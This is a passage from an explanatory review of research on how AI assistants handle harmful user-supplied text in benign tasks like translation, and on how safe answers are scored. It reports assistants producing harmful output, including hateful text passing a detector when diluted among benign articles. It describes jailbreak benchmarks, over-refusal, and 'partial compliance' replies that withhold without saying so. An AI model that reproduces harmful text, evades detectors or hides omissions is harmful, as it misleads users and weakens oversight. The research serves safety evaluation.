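In March 2026, Chu, Qu and colleagues published *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, which tests the second kind of request. The researchers had an uncensored language model write texts on ten kinds of harm, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. They then asked nine assistants to perform nine tasks on each text, including translating, summarising and explaining it, and writing a story from it. In this main test, the whole text was harmful and only the instruction was benign.

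Here is the average number of harmful responses that each text produced, out of nine:

| Assistant | Harmful responses out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 | 3.9 |
| Vicuna | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9 |
| Gemma | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 |

The two newest commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over the nine models, 51% of the texts led to a harmful response when the task was translation, but only 7% did when the task was to write new posts on the same topic. Assistants seem to check what they write from their own knowledge more strictly than what they copy from the user.

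A response counted as harmful if the moderation tool flagged it, and the tool agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. The tool will flag almost any faithful translation of a harmful text, so for translation requests the score mostly measures whether the assistant translated the text.

### Harmful share, repetition and position

Chu and colleagues then varied the harmful share of the text. They shortened 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens each and asked six older models to translate inputs made of ten segments of that length. An input that was 30% harmful had three copies of one hateful segment, followed by seven harmless segments. They judged these responses by hand because the moderation tool was unreliable on mixed output.

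As the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful responses fell by 49 percentage points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3, though it did not fall at every step. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at every share. Vicuna's output became erratic at low shares, so its results are weak evidence about refusal. The first four models behaved somewhat like the detectors in *LongGuard*, letting more harmful content through when more of the surrounding text was benign.

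The size of this effect is uncertain because the test repeated segments. A text that was half harmful contained the same hateful message five times. In a separate test, replacing five copies with five different hateful segments lowered GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses by 30 points. Testing the harmful share with varied segments would probably have shown a steeper fall in harmful responses. Some models also responded to the repetition by asking the user to stop, instead of translating the text.

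In the position test, which used one hateful segment among five, most models gave the most harmful responses when the hateful segment was in the middle. Llama 3 translated it 80% of the time when it came third. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo were exceptions because they skipped the middle of the text, which received the same score as refusing to translate the hateful segment.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro weren't in these two tests, but another experiment tested them with a detector that screened requests before they reached the assistant. Each input contained three harmless news articles and one hateful text, which came second and made up about a fifth of the input. With Llama Guard 2 as the detector, GPT-5.2 produced harmful translations of 96% of the hateful texts and Gemini 3 Pro of 83%. A detector can only block requests, so without one the assistants would presumably translate at least as many.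 When the detector checked 300 words at a time, the rates fell to 17% and 16%.

### Asking for a safety check first

An assistant may translate a harmful text because it can't recognise the harm, or because nothing in the task makes it check. To find out which, Chu and colleagues told the six older models to check each of the 94 hateful texts for safety before translating it. The rate of harmful responses fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to below 5% for the other five. Each model followed its own verdict in at least 93% of cases, refusing to translate texts it had called harmful and translating the others.

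The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but don't always use this ability. The result fits that explanation, but all 94 texts were harmful, so an assistant that responded to the instruction by refusing every translation would also have got a perfect score. The test would need to include harmless texts to rule this out.

### Is it wrong to translate a harmful text?

Chu and colleagues argue that an assistant should refuse to translate harmful material, as a conscientious human translator would. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention a man convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda, partly by translating extremist books and videos.

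In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote instructions for assistants. Under one of them, classifying, summarising, translating or analysing harmful content is a safe task, provided the result doesn't enable harm. Moderators, police officers, historians and the targets of abuse have good reasons to want a hateful text translated.

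The case for refusing is stronger for the flat guide's gas instructions. Translating them would let people who couldn't use them before do so, whatever the translator thinks of them. Translating an insult can also expose new victims to it, but it can equally help someone report it. The tests of harmful share, position and safety checks used only hateful texts, for which the right answer is especially disputed. Chu and colleagues accept that refusals could go too far with less targeted content, such as an explanation of what a slur means.

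### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, encourages a model to do the acceptable part of a partly harmful request. In the first stage, the model gets a prompt with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. Training then uses the prompt without the policy, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

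In the second stage, one grader scores the safety of each answer from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness on the same scale. Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores to get the reward. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or by offering a safe alternative. Here are some invented scores for a checklist based on the flat guide:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
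| Checklist that includes the gas instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with an offer to write a general checklist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checklist from the other nineteen paragraphs | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The older method gave a correct refusal full marks, however unhelpful it was. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the partial checklist the highest reward, but it doesn't make safety an absolute limit. An answer with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a minor violation that lowers its safety to 0.8 gets a higher reward than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7.

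Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, which they sorted by the user's apparent intent into benign, malicious, and "dual-use" (possibly either). They compared two versions of the same model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Among safe answers, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher for benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so much of the gain on malicious prompts probably came from adding safety advice or alternatives to refusals.

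GPT-5 showed larger gains over the older o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 43% of o3's.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts on prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

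*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* provides another reason to judge answers rather than requests. Across 41,944 answers from seven open models, prompt labels matched answer labels only 50.5% of the time, mostly because models responded safely to prompts labeled "malicious". Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful answer, only 18 did so for all seven. The mismatch between labels is probably smaller for ordinary harmful requests, since about 84% of the malicious prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which don't necessarily ask for anything harmful.

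### Developers' published rules

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal behaviour along with its training. According to Yuan and colleagues, the old policy was based on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves operate may therefore get a broad overview of common methods, but no detailed instructions.

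An important exception is that the assistant should refuse even general information it would otherwise give if a user clearly states a harmful aim. This makes sense when a user who wants to gas a neighbour also asks how air moves between flats, because the answer could help with the attack. The rule fits less well if the user instead asks how to bleed a radiator, because refusing wouldn't make the attack any harder. It might still be reasonable to end a conversation with someone who has announced a plan to kill.

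Anthropic's rule is that Claude should be open about any part of a task it isn't doing, so Claude couldn't drop the eleventh paragraph from a translation and present the rest as complete.

The latest version of OpenAI's general rules dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Together, faithfulness to intent and harm minimisation favour doing the harmless part of a partly harmful request when that wouldn't contribute to the harmful part.

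General values don't settle harder cases, such as whether to translate a hateful paragraph for a stranger. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds OpenAI's new rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

### System prompts that ask for partial help

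A company that builds a product on an assistant can add its own rules in a system prompt, the instructions that the assistant receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. One group calls for partial help, with instructions such as "answer the benign part, omit harmful operational details, and redirect to safe alternatives".

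They tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests to see whether system prompts made the models better at telling the two apart or just more willing to refuse. To separate these effects, they used two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the fraction of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the fraction of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·(z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a fraction to a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A higher d′ means that the model discriminates better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Here is an invented example:

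| Change in behaviour | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| More refusals of both kinds | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The system prompts mostly caused the first kind of change. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that prioritised refusal than with prompts that prioritised answering. More detailed instructions lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At these averages, a model would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones with vague prompts, and about 80% and 6% with the most detailed prompts. The instruction to run a safety check before translating may have worked the same way.

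The prompts that asked for partial help raised the share of responses giving limited, safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%. The share stayed low partly because many of the requests were entirely safe, so the responses had nothing to leave out.

The evidence on whether these prompts improved discrimination is weaker, because the d′ calculation treats partial help as a failure to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a new prompt turns 20 of those refusals into safe, limited help. The model does no more harm, but H, the share of harmful requests it refuses, falls from 80% to 60%. If it still refuses 10% of harmless requests, d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.53. The study therefore gives good evidence that system prompts shift a model's readiness to refuse, but its d′ values may not show an improvement in how well the model separates the acceptable part of a request from the rest.

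The response labels are also uncertain. A small language model assigned them without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 responses. Most disagreements involved safe, limited help. The three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal test, so their individual scores are imprecise.

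### Scoring an answer that is partly harmful

An answer can also combine refusal and compliance. In the translation study, some assistants apologised for being unable to write a story from a harmful text but offered a harmful summary instead. A scorer who looks for an apology would count that answer as safe, while treating any cooperation as unsafe would catch it but also penalise a careful partial answer.

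*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each answer two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it makes the act easier to carry out. For most kinds of harm, an answer breaks the rules if either score is 2. For privacy violations and sexual content, only enablement counts.

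A request for a checklist from the flat guide might produce these scores:

| Answer | Legitimization | Enablement | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear refusal | 0 | 0 | No |
| Nineteen paragraphs, with a warning that the other is dangerous | 0 | 0 | No |
| Neutral remark that some cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed | 1 | 1 | No |
| All twenty paragraphs, without comment | 2 | 2 | Yes |
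| Condemnation of the gas attack, followed by its steps | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Praise for the attack, without any steps | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Enablement works like the any-harm rule applied to the answer, because the nineteen harmless paragraphs don't offset the gas instructions. Adding a sentence of condemnation can lower the legitimization score but not the enablement score. Reusable hateful rhetoric can count as enablement, so a fluent translation of a hateful text could break the rules even if it comes with a disapproving note.

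Nine reviewers rated the same 40 answers and agreed more on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) than on the scores for legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person labelled the rest of the 859 answers used to check the automated scorer.

The automated scorer passed 16.4% of the violating answers in that set and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the scorer would then flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, and it flagged only 18.7% of the answers to adversarial prompts and 11.1% of the answers to ordinary ones. It is probably more accurate on the benchmark's many plain refusals than on the mixed answers that the two scores are meant to handle.

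These studies don't measure how often an assistant answers only the harmless half of a joined request. Each request in Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal test is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. OpenAI's sample of real prompts may include joined requests, but each prompt gets a single intent label.

Directly testing how an assistant responds to a request that joins a harmful question with a harmless one would require scoring the two halves separately. Suppose one assistant refuses all of 100 such requests, and another answers only the harmless question in each. Neither gives a harmful answer, so they get the same harm score, but the first answers 0% of the harmless questions and the second answers 100%. The experimenter should also ask each harmless question alone and with a second harmless question, because an assistant may overlook one of two questions for reasons unrelated to safety.

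### How users rate partial answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, such as a request for classic jokes that the user might rework into insults. The researchers told participants which motive to imagine and showed them a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The best-rated refusal was "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail. It reduced participants' positive reactions, such as satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

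Participants liked full answers best, even when they were imagining a malicious motive, so their ratings can't be used to decide how much an assistant should reveal. The ratings show only which kind of refusal annoys people least. The participants were also playing a role, and someone who really needed the information might be less happy with a vague reply.

Zheng and colleagues found that the nine language models they tested rarely used partial compliance. They also tested six reward models, which score answers during training, and these often ranked partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal. Training with such scores could make assistants less likely to give the kind of refusal that users prefer.

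In this study, partial compliance means giving a deliberately vague reply without saying that anything is being withheld, which would conflict with Anthropic's rule on openness. An assistant that does the harmless half of a joined request can instead answer that half fully and openly refuse the other, for example by explaining how to bleed the radiator and declining to discuss the gas. Users might rate that quite differently.
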